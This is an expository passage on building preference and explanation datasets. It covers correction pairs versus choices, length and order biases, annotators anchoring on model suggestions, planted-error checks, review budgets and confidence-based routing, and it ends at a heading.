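Reading two short explanations takes about 15 seconds at the pace of Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters. Zouhar and colleagues' translators took nearly a minute to mark the errors in an 18-word segment, without rewriting anything. The tasks differ, but a correction clearly has to improve a model several times as much as a choice does to justify the extra time.

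D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested whether it does, with models in place of people. They built four sets of answer pairs from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. In one set, GPT-4 Turbo made small improvements to Llama's answer. In two others, a model judge chose between two answers, either both from Llama or both from other models. In the last, a new GPT-4 Turbo answer was always labeled better than Llama's. The pairs with revised answers gave the best results. With a training method that controls whether each answer becomes more or less likely, they raised Llama's score on a general test by 7.65%, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo.

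The close match between draft and revision probably helped, because it shows the model which changes made the answer better. The revised answers also came from a stronger model, but that probably doesn't explain the gain by itself, since the fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers had the same advantage and did worse.

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) took one answer from each of two models for 60,000 prompts and labelled the pairs in two ways. In one version, a scoring model judged each pair. In the other, the answer from the generally stronger model always won, regardless of the quality of the individual answers. The scoring model chose the stronger model's answer only about 70% of the time, so the two versions disagreed on roughly 30% of pairs.

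Before training, a small Llama model won 14.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a chat benchmark, after a correction for length. Training on the individual judgements raised this to 20.0%, while training on the fixed labels lowered it to 10.3%. The stronger model used more emojis, and the model trained on the fixed labels began to use more of them too. Assuming that an expert's rationale is always better than a model's, or the reverse, also produces fixed labels.

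Pairs sampled from the Llama model itself did even better, at 22.8%. That comparison is less fair, because Huang and Goyal built those pairs from the best and worst of five samples but had only one answer from each model for the others.

### AIGI-Holmes: opposed prompts and corrections

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *AIGI-Holmes*, built a detector that explains why an image is real or AI-generated. They used both opposed prompts and corrections, in the following steps:

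1. They collected 65,000 images. Of these, 45,000 came from existing detection datasets, and 20,000 had typical defects such as malformed hands, garbled text or impossible physics, which specialist programs had helped to find.
2. Four open-weight models wrote explanations. For the general images, the prompt gave the correct label and 13 aspects to consider, such as edges, shadows and texture. For the defective images, it named the kind of defect.
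3. The four models graded one another's explanations from 1 to 5, and the pipeline kept those with the best combined scores. The detector learned to write explanations from these.
4. A prompt with the false label produced an opposing explanation, which became the rejected half of a pair.
5. Three of the researchers and two trained annotators read the detector's own explanations for another 2,000 images and suggested changes. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that handles text, rewrote the explanations accordingly.
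6. Models suggested the changes for a further 2,000 images with known defects, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote those explanations too.
7. The researchers trained the detector with DPO on both kinds of pair.

The jury's four members were not fully independent. Two of the models gave very highly correlated scores, possibly because both were built on the same language model. Most of the explanations that survived came from a third model, Pixtral.

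A published pair of explanations generated with opposed prompts shows the weakness of that method. Both describe an image of electric cars at a charging station. The preferred explanation is that the image is fake because the shadows point in different directions, the edges are too smooth and the cars could be parked more neatly. The rejected one is that it is real because the shadows agree and the edges are natural. A model can tell the two apart from the opening sentence alone, so training on the pair mainly teaches it the verdict. Training also rewards the claim about the shadows, which no person has checked against the picture.

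Correction pairs start from the detector's actual mistakes. In one pair, the detector described extra fingers on an older couple doing yoga but missed the woman's extra leg. An annotator pointed this out, and the rewritten explanation includes the leg. It also rewords the description of the hands, so the leg is not the only difference between the two explanations.

The table compares the detector with and without DPO.

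| Measure | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on an older benchmark | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| Word overlap with reference explanations (BLEU-1) | 0.445 | 0.622 |
| Overlap that also counts synonyms (METEOR) | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Average rating by the four models, out of 5 | 4.08 | 4.16 |
| Human rating (Elo) | 10.67 | 11.42 |

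The jump in word overlap, which appears to be the largest gain, is the least informative because DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the reference explanations. A detector that had learned its phrasing would score higher without detecting anything new in the images. The other overlap measure fell slightly. The model ratings barely changed, and the four models that gave them had also written the training explanations.

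The human rating is better evidence. People compared explanations for 100 images two at a time, and Zhou and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess with the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. The published figures seem to be in hundreds, since every model started at 1,000 and the seven ratings average 10. On that scale, a lead of 75 points means that people would prefer the explanation from the DPO version

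$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-75/400}}\approx 0.61$$

or 61% of the time. That is a real but modest improvement, and 100 images leave the figure uncertain by several points.

The researchers compared DPO with no DPO, but they did not test the opposed-prompt pairs separately from the corrections, or the human corrections separately from those by models, so it is unknown how much of DPO's effect came from people. Human-suggested corrections made up 3% to 4% of the pairs, depending on whether the opposed prompts covered 45,000 images or all 65,000, since the paper gives both figures. These corrections may still have mattered more than their share suggests, because they were the only pairs in which a person had looked for errors.

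Three training runs would have settled the question: one on the opposed-prompt pairs alone, one on the pairs plus 2,000 model corrections, and one on the pairs plus 2,000 human corrections. Both sets of corrections would have to cover the same images, because the models in this project worked on pictures with known defects, which are easier to correct.

### Length, order and polish

A model trained on pairs can learn from any consistent difference between the winners and the losers. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference into three parts: the quality people prefer, shallow features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. Random variation only means the model needs more pairs, but shallow features are worse because the model can learn them instead of the quality.

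Length is the most familiar shallow feature. In the ratings of recommendation explanations described earlier, both people and models scored longer texts higher. Corrections can also favor longer texts. Zhou and colleagues show a pair of explanations about a teddy bear with a metal block on its head. The rejected version lists five reasons, and the preferred one lists eight, several of them repeated. A detector trained on many such pairs could learn to write more reasons instead of better ones.

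A project can check for length bias by calculating how often the longer answer won. If it won 70% of the time, either the longer answers were better or the annotators were rewarding length. Pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10% can help distinguish these explanations, since a preference for sound evidence should still appear in those pairs. For training, a project can match the lengths of the answers in each pair, or at least include enough pairs in which the shorter answer won. Zhou and colleagues told the model judges to ignore length and position, but this doesn't show that the judges did so.

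The order of the answers is easier to control. The annotation tool should randomize it separately for each annotator. Some people will still favor the left-hand answer when they are unsure, but this adds noise instead of favoring one source. Out of 1,000 randomly placed pairs, the left-hand answer should win about 500 times, and a count outside 469 to 531 would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. Showing a few pairs again with the sides swapped reveals which annotators favor one side.

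Polish is harder to remove because good writing is partly what readers want. But fluent rationales can also persuade readers of wrong answers, so a project should settle the label before asking annotators to choose between rationales. It should also edit both sides of a pair in the same way. In the correction pairs from Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten only the preferred side, so the model's style reliably identified it. Zhou and colleagues could have had DeepSeek-V3 reword the rejected draft too, without changing its claims, or applied the annotators' changes directly.

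Even a model told to make small changes may embellish an answer. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, Llama counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number but also added an unnecessary remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

### Correcting only the faulty part

RLHF-V is the best-known early attempt to limit the difference between the preferred and rejected answers to the error itself. Yu and colleagues worked with models that describe images and often mention things that are not in them. They found that annotators struggled to rank two long descriptions with different mistakes, and that even the better one might not contain the right answer. They therefore had annotators correct the false segments in a single description and leave the rest unchanged.

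The dataset has about 1,400 descriptions, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. This method would correct the road sign's candidate B by replacing the false claim about the shadow with a mention of the bright patch behind the lettering, and would leave any accurate wording unchanged.

Ordinary DPO gives every word equal weight, including those that both versions share. Yu and colleagues gave words in the corrected segments five times the weight of the others. If 8 of 64 words have changed, their share of the total weight rises from 13% (8/64) to 42% (40/96).

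On a test of 146 prompts, people found at least one false statement in 74.7% of the original model's answers and in 55.5% of the final model's. The widely quoted 34.8% reduction applies only to false statements about objects, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Before using the corrections, the researchers trained the model on human-written answers to short questions about images, which by itself lowered the overall figure to 65.1%. The corrections therefore produced about half of the overall drop, but all of the drop in object errors.

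The extra weight had little effect. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections gave an overall figure of 57.5%, a difference of about three answers out of 146. A project can therefore start with ordinary DPO and put its effort into the corrections.

Yu and colleagues also compared corrections with rankings. Their model, trained on 200 corrections, gave about as many false answers as one trained on 2,200 rankings from another project. Taken at face value, this means corrections are cheaper as long as each takes less than about 11 times as long as a ranking. But the rankings came from different annotators and covered different answers, so some of the advantage may come from better data rather than the form of the feedback.

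Later work still marks the faulty part of an answer, but often without people. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses a model to judge which sentences are factual. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) makes a similar argument about newer reinforcement learning methods, which usually give a whole answer one reward even if only a small part is false.

### Training on edited drafts

Besides using an edited draft as half of a preference pair, developers can train a model to reproduce the corrected text directly, which is supervised fine-tuning, or use the amount of editing as a measure of the draft's faults. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these uses on summaries and emails. A language model edited the drafts according to hidden preferences, such as brevity or a question-and-answer format. A thorough version of this editor applied all the preferences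 to every draft, while a partial version applied only some each time.

The table shows how much a thorough editor still had to change after training, as a proportion of the draft's length. Lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
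| DPO on draft and edit | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, fine-tuning helped a great deal when the edits were thorough but hardly at all when they were partial. A partly corrected text is better than the draft but still a poor text to imitate. DPO uses only the fact that the corrected text is better, and it beat fine-tuning after partial edits. With thorough edits of summaries, though, DPO made the model worse than it was without training. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even after the researchers tried many settings.

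Combining the two methods worked by far the best for summaries but had no advantage over DPO for emails. Simulated editors are also more consistent than people, so a project should compare the methods on its own edits. For this comparison, annotators should record whether they corrected every fault they found or only the worst one. Fully corrected rationales can then be used as texts to imitate, and partly corrected ones only as the preferred version in a pair.

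## How seeing a model's suggestion changes an annotator's judgement

Annotators who edit a model's draft or choose between drafts read the model's text first, so it may influence their answers. Researchers measure this effect, called anchoring, by comparing those answers with answers from a control group that sees no model output.

### The same quotes with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran such a comparison with 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 quotes from New York discussion groups about Covid-19 and vaccination. For each quote, they ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision. Five people labelled each quote. A control group saw only the quote. Three other groups also saw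 GPT-4's labels, one as a list under the quote, one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one as highlights on the answer form.

Workers took longer with suggestions, spending 78 or 79 seconds per quote with a list and 66 seconds with highlights, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which probably explains part of the difference.

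To measure the influence on the labels, the researchers calculated the share of GPT-4's picks that the crowd had also chosen, using three definitions of the crowd's choice.

| Annotators who must choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The quotes, the available labels and GPT-4's picks were the same in every group, so the rise must come from showing people the picks. Workers don't seem to have been clicking carelessly. Each also answered two easy questions on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial, and the failure rate of about 12% did not change significantly with suggestions. But this check doesn't cover hard questions, where a suggestion can more easily change the answer. The assisted workers also reported understanding the task better and feeling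 more confident, so asking annotators about their experience won't reveal the problem.

The suggestions changed what someone would conclude from the data. Unaided workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, and workers who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. GPT-4 used the label only 12 times by the paper's count, so the suggestions may also have led workers to apply it to quotes where GPT-4 hadn't suggested it.

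Showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions raised its test score. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its answers were identical in both tests, so the increase came entirely from the change in labels. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Using one model's proposals to build a test for another only partly solves the problem, because the two models' labels matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the unaided crowd's. A test built with GPT-4's help would therefore probably inflate Llama's score too.

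These results don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The task is subjective, and the unaided workers agreed only poorly to moderately in a trial. Someone scanning 20 options can also easily overlook one that applies, so some of the suggestions may have been good reminders. The experiment measures how far people moved towards the model's suggestions. Showing whether this improved their labels would require a different kind of test.

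### Why agreement also rises

When several annotators see the same suggestion, they agree more with each other as well as with the model. Suppose each of two annotators copies the suggestion on a share $c$ of the items, chosen at random, and judges the rest independently. Let $A_0$ be how often they agree when neither copies, and $m$ how often an independent judgement happens to match the suggestion. Their total agreement is then

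$$A = c^2 + 2c(1-c)\,m + (1-c)^2 A_0$$

Copying a model's suggestions can raise agreement between annotators while lowering their accuracy. For example, suppose two annotators label yes-or-no items, with equal numbers of each answer, and each is right 82% of the time, with independent mistakes. Unaided, they agree on 70% of items, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40. If suggestions are then generated by coin toss and each annotator independently copies them 80% of the time, both copy on 64% of items and always agree there. They also agree on the 16% of items where only one copies and the answers happen to match, and on another 3% where neither copies. Total agreement rises to 83% and alpha to 0.66, but accuracy falls to 56%.

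Good suggestions also raise agreement, so the statistic can't distinguish the two cases. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had students label tweets by their attitude to government measures. Seven students worked unaided, and seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.48 in the unaided group and 0.78 in the group with suggestions, and accuracy was 71% and 91% respectively.

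Here agreement and label accuracy both rose, but the researchers measured accuracy on tweets from the same 200, for which 97% of the suggestions were right. The model was right on only 68% of tweets held out of its training. With suggestions of that quality, agreement would probably still have risen, but accuracy might have risen much less or even fallen.

A project that wants to report agreement as evidence of quality should therefore calculate it on a human-only control.

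### What an accompanying rationale adds

Annotators building an explanation dataset usually see an argument as well as a label. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this by comparing three screens, which gave no help, the model's label, or the label with the model's explanation. Participants worked on SNLI sentence pairs and on stance detection (deciding what position a text takes on an issue).

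According to a summary from Megagon Labs, which took part in the study, participants labelled SNLI most accurately when they saw both the model's label and its explanation. For stance detection, accuracy did not differ significantly whether participants had no help, saw the label alone, or saw both. When the model was right, participants were more accurate the more help they had, but when it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate than having no help, and adding the explanation made no further difference.

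Suggestions improve annotators' accuracy overall only if the model is right often enough. If a correct suggestion raises accuracy by $g$ points and a wrong one lowers it by $l$, the share of correct suggestions must exceed $l/(g+l)$. With a gain of 5 points and a loss of 15, for example, the model has to be right more than 75% of the time. In the workflow that Wang and colleagues propose, a second model picks out the labels most likely to be wrong and sends only those to people. Showing the label does the most harm on these items, so it may be better to hide it there, even in a project that shows labels everywhere else.

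In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's arguments affect people's judgements of plausibility. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both, giving 3,000 ratings in total. The table averages the results for the two collections of questions.

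| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments for a wrong answer made it seem more plausible, but arguments against a correct answer had the largest effect, lowering its rating by more than a point. For example, "bedroom" is the correct answer to a question about where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms, which is true but would have occurred to few readers on their own.

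Oddly, raters judged correct answers less plausible when shown arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt, or that calling an answer merely "plausible" undersells it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so part of the drop could also reflect a different group of raters.

That concern doesn't affect comparisons between the three kinds of argument. These clearly show that the same wrong answer can gain or lose almost a point depending on which argument people read. Longer arguments moved ratings barely more than shorter ones did.

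For dataset builders, the last column of the table matters most. An annotator who checks labels has to tell right answers from wrong ones, and every kind of argument made the two look more alike. Showing both sides restored only a little of the lost difference between them.

The two studies' results are also compatible. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the label alone had already pulled people towards the wrong answer, so a weak explanation had little further effect. Palta and colleagues had no condition in which the model endorsed an answer without arguing for it. Both results are a further reason to settle the label before anyone reads its rationale.

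### Why translators seemed less affected

More reassuringly, Zouhar and colleagues judged automation bias to be low among translators who worked from pre-filled error highlights. The translators still caught errors the model had left unmarked. Unlike Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers, they were professionals, they could check a translation against its source, and the model had shown them places to look instead of finished answers.

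A model's suggestions seem to influence professional experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts labelled the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India with topics from a list of 20. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their agreement with GPT-4 averaged a kappa of 0.44 on the unaided interviews and 0.72 on the others, and it was higher with suggestions for every expert and every interview. As with the crowdworkers, the model's measured performance improved, with precision rising from 44% to 71%.

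Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked faster with suggestions, going from 96 words a minute to 225. This average covers only three people, because interruptions spoiled the fourth expert's timings. One of the three sped up by 18% and another worked almost four times as fast, so the size of the saving is very uncertain. The experts may have sped up when the crowdworkers did not because suggestions save more searching in long interviews than in short quotes, and because the experts did not have to rate the suggestions for each passage.

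In an earlier stage of the study, two of the experts drew up a list of topics from scratch and ended with 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended with 12, mostly by merging and deleting entries. The final list of 20, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4's list had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly even though it appeared in only a small part of the interviews. An annotator who starts from a model's list of cues in a photograph could likewise tidy the list without adding cues it missed.

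However, Beck, Lee and colleagues cite several older studies in which experts showed no measurable bias. A sample of four policy experts is enough to show that experts can be biased, but too small to show how strongly experts are affected in general.

Annotators can catch many wrong suggestions when they know how to check them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value attributed to an AI, and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why. Workers caught 82% of the values with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% when spotting the error required applying a rule about which emissions count.

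The low figure looks like anchoring, but workers' responses to another table suggest that it is mostly confusion. The suggested value in that table was correct, but seeing why required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers accepted it, though anyone simply following the AI would have. The study also had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the workers would have made by themselves. Its results are better evidence of which errors reviewers miss than of how strongly suggestions influence them.

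The third difference, between a place to look and a verdict, is plausible but less well tested. A highlighted word sends the translator back to the text to check for an error, whereas an annotator can simply agree with a suggested label. But the contrast between the two results also depends on what the researchers measured. Zouhar and colleagues planted errors without highlights, so they tested whether people overlook errors the model hasn't marked, while Schroeder and colleagues tested whether people adopt the model's suggestions. The translators were also strongly influenced by that second measure, since they ended up with more than three times as many marked errors as their unaided colleagues.

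The translators were therefore probably more influenced by the suggestions than the phrase "low automation bias" implies. Of the three explanations, the ability to check a suggestion quickly against the item has the best support, but none of these experiments varies one factor while holding the others fixed. A project could do so cheaply with a few hundred edited and authentic photographs. Half the annotators would see only a box and the other half only the word "edited", with a known share of both wrong.

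### Judging first

The most direct remedy is to have people answer before they see the proposal. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled what short sentences in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, without seeing the models' predictions. For example, "My grandchildren are playing a lot" implies that the speaker is elderly. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where an annotator and a model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

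Gao and colleagues chose this order because of findings by Schroeder, Choi and their colleagues. Gao's team did not compare it with the usual order, so nobody knows how much anchoring it prevented. The model may also have influenced the labels through the annotators' guidelines, which GPT-4o helped to draw up.

Annotators who judge before seeing the proposal lose the time a draft would have saved and spend more on a second look. That is practical for a label but not for a mask or a paragraph, so an explanation project could limit it to the parts that take seconds. For the road sign, the annotator would say whether the photograph is edited and click once on the most suspicious spot, then see the proposed box and rationale. If the tool saves the answers from before and after, the project can also measure how often the proposal changes people's minds. Some of those changes will be corrections,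 so the project still needs verified answers for a sample to tell them from new errors. People may also defend a first answer because they have already given it, which would introduce a different bias.

### Showing two conflicting outputs

When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so an annotator who sees both knows to check. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, applied this to French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models transcribed each entry, and the pipeline accepted every field on which they agreed. Where they differed, a person saw the page with both versions and typed the correct text. A second pair of models and a second person repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled any remaining differences. On the full benchmark of 13,595 fields, the first-round reviewers had to review only 12% and 14%.

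Yi argues that showing the reviewer two readings reduces anchoring because there is no single suggestion to accept or reject, but the study has no comparison group to test that. In one of the study's two remaining errors, the reviewer chose between two wrong readings. The directory lists a doctor named Taibout, whose name breaks across two lines with a hyphen after "Tai". One model read "Taitbout" and another "Taihout", and the reviewer picked the first. The other pair of models had agreed on "Taitbout", so the mistake reached the final dataset without another check. A reviewer who sees two options tends to look for the better one, so the form should make it just as easy to give a third answer.

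The ratings from Palta and colleagues also suggest a risk in this method. Readers who saw arguments on both sides separated right from wrong answers less well than readers who saw none. An annotator can check conflicting labels or transcriptions against the item, but conflicting persuasive rationales may only move the annotator's judgement towards the middle.

The method requires a second model and a rule for deciding when two outputs differ. The rule is simple for names and numbers, but for rationales a program would have to compare the labels, the boxes or the cited evidence. People only spot-check the fields where the models agree. Yi's check of 60 such fields found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 5%.

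### Hiding the source

Telling annotators that a suggestion came from AI made little difference in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Workers found the list about equally helpful whether or not they were told, and the overlap with GPT-4's picks was above 80% in both groups. Hiding the source of a single suggestion is therefore unlikely to help much.

Hiding which label came from the model makes more sense when someone has to choose between a person's answer and a model's. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had one expert and one model label whether 1,615 claims from forum posts were worth fact-checking. A second expert settled the 754 disagreements, seeing both labels in random order without knowing which came from the model. The second expert agreed with the first expert in 78% of these cases, with the model in 18%, and with neither in the rest.

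The final labels agreed well with a separate set made entirely by people (kappa 0.80), although both sets included the first expert's labels, which raises the figure. The process took about 2,400 human judgements, against about 4,900 for the all-human set. The judge clearly did not defer to the model, but the effect of blinding is untested because there was no second judge who knew the sources.

Hiding the source of a label from annotators takes almost no effort, but hiding the source of a rationale may not work at all, because polished writing often reveals that a model wrote it. Rewording the model and human rationales in the same style, as suggested for preference pairs, would help but adds a step.

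### Planting errors and tracking acceptance

A project can also plant proposals it knows are wrong and count how many the annotators catch. This measures over-acceptance directly, as long as the planted errors resemble the model's real ones. Annotators in the emissions study caught 82% of mistyped digits but missed more than two-thirds of the errors involving the counting rules, so a test that planted only mistyped digits would have overestimated how many errors they caught. For photographs, the planted errors should include plausible but false claims about the right object, because proposers often make that mistake.

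Planted errors take up annotation time, and someone has to remove them afterwards. If annotators catch 77% of errors, an estimate of that rate from 50 planted errors is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction, and an estimate from 200 is uncertain by about 6. In a dataset of 10,000 items, 200 planted errors add only 2% to the work.

It is less clear whether planted errors make people more careful. The translators accepted fewer highlights just after meeting a planted error. But Beck, Eckman and colleagues began with three wrong suggestions for half of their participants and three correct ones for the rest, and the two groups judged the next seven about equally well. Annotators for Open Images learned to reject loose boxes through feedback, so telling people when they have missed a planted error might work better, but neither experiment tested this.

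Incentives have not helped much either. Beck, Eckman and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but it had no meaningful effect. They also required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions than those who only had to click "incorrect". They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% compared with 66%).

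In an explanation dataset, rejecting a suggestion often means rewriting a paragraph, which gives annotators a strong reason to accept flawed suggestions. One option is to let annotators reject with one click and have someone else make the repair. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, which is a reason not to recruit only enthusiasts.

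Tracking how often each annotator accepts proposals takes almost no extra work, since the tool already records it, and it is a good way to catch annotators who have stopped working. Beck, Lee and colleagues removed the labels of one student who accepted almost every suggestion and spent less than a second on each. In their main group with suggestions, students accepted 73% in the first round and 72% in the second, which the researchers took as a sign that the students remained critical.

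A steady acceptance rate is weak evidence that an annotator is checking the model's proposals. If the model is right 80% of the time, an annotator who accepts every correct proposal and rejects every wrong one has an acceptance rate of 80%, the same as an annotator who accepts 80% of proposals at random. Researchers can distinguish the two by planting errors among the proposals, because the first annotator will accept none of the errors and the second will accept about 80% of them.

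## Where to spend human time

A project can plant errors to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. To compare review plans, it also needs to know what share of proposals are wrong, how long it takes to review a proposal and how long it takes to fix a wrong one.

### A budget for 10,000 items

In this illustrative example, a model drafts 10,000 rationales, and 40% of them are wrong. Reviewing a rationale takes 30 seconds, and fixing a wrong one takes another 60. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors, fix every error they catch and leave correct rationales alone. ManipBench's reviewers had less time, at most 13.5 seconds each.

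If one person reviews each item, reading takes 83 hours. The reviewers find 3,200 of the 4,000 errors and spend 53 hours fixing them. This takes 137 hours in total and leaves 800 errors. The table compares this with plans that use a second review or a flag, which is any signal that picks out suspicious items. The flag used here marks 4,000 items, which contain 85% of the errors.

| Plan | Hours | Items still wrong |
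|---|---|---|
| Review the flagged items once | 79 | 12.8% |
| Review the flagged items twice | 121 | 7.4% |
| Review everything once | 137 | 8.0% |
| Review everything twice | 231 | 1.6% |

The plans differ in how much time it takes to remove one error. If a share $q$ of the items in a pile is wrong, reviewers catch a share $k$ of the errors, a review takes $r$ seconds and a fix takes $f$, then

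$$\text{time per error removed}=\frac{r}{qk}+f$$

In the flagged pile, 85% of the items are wrong, and the first review takes 104 seconds per error corrected. After that review, 17% of the flagged items are still wrong, compared with 10% of the unflagged items. A second review of the flagged items therefore takes 281 seconds per error corrected, while a first review of the unflagged items takes 435. As a result, reviewing the flagged items twice takes fewer hours and leaves fewer errors than reviewing everything once. The drawback is that nobody reviews the unflagged pile, so its 600 errors remain, and they may all be of one kind.

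### How anchoring undermines a second review

The 1.6% in the table assumes that the second reviewer catches 80% of the errors the first one missed. But the errors that get past one person tend to be the ones that would get past anyone. Let $m$ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error. Two people working separately both miss it with probability $m^2$, and the average of $m^2$ over all errors is

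$$\overline{m^2}=\bar m^{\,2}+\text{Var}(m)$$

If every error has the same 20% chance of being missed, the variance is zero and 4% of the errors survive two reviews. The average is also 20% if half the errors are so obvious that everyone catches them and the other half are so plausible that each reviewer misses 40% of them. In that case, 8% of the errors survive, which leaves 3.2% of the dataset wrong instead of 1.6%. In the worst case, every reviewer misses the same fifth of the errors, so the 83-hour second review removes none of them.

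Anchoring makes two reviewers more likely to miss the same errors, because both read the same persuasive draft. If the second reviewer can see that the first approved the draft, that approval is another influence to resist. To measure the effect, a project can plant errors in drafts and count how many the second reviewer catches among those the first missed.

As with labels, high agreement won't reveal the problem. For *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, a person reviewed 64 model-assisted annotations of errors in models' answers. The reviewer could see the annotations and agreed with them in 57 cases (89%) on whether the answer contained a definite error. The paper rightly doesn't treat that figure as a measure of accuracy.

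Reviewers can also catch far fewer errors than a project assumes. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) had people record how papers had annotated their data, then rechecked 100 records that had passed human quality control and found that 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors were human-written annotations recorded as model-generated. The recheck used GPT-4.1 mini's output, so anchoring may have affected that figure too.

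### Routing by confidence

The simplest way to choose items for human review is by the model's own confidence. People review the items the model is unsure about, and the pipeline accepts the rest. This works if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested this on tasks such as detecting emotion, persuasion and political ideology. They compared 19 language models with Jev, a commercial model that only chooses from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option. The language models gave their confidence in words. The table shows the median result over the tasks for five of the models at a 90% threshold.

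| Model | Items at or above 90% confidence | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.2% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.9% | 86.2% |
| Jev | 37.6% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.2% | 63.7% |

The same threshold gives very different results for different models. With Fable 5.1, a project could skip about a fifth of the items at little risk. With Luna, the project would skip most of the items, and more than a third of the skipped items would be wrong.

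The accuracy of a model's confident answers also varies by task. Jev's confident answers were 92% accurate for features of Indian English, where the researchers had expected its confidence to be least reliable. When judging empathy in peer conversations, Jev was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items and wrong on 62% of those. Skipping human review of those items would have left nearly half the dataset wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore recommend checking the model against a small human-labelled sample for each task before trusting any confidence threshold.

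A project could send uncertain items to a second model first, and give annotators only those that are still uncertain afterward. When researchers kept Jev's answers at 80% confidence or above and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash, median accuracy was 67.4%, at 56% of the cost of using Gemini alone, which had a median accuracy of 67.8%.

With an open-weight model, a project can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared probes with other signals for choosing which answers to financial questions people should review. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, choosing them with the probe caught more of the errors than using the model's own estimate that its answer was true, by 7.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 12 points for Gemma-2-9B. Using some of those checks on visibly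 uncertain answers first did not reliably improve on the probe alone.

### Routing by disagreement

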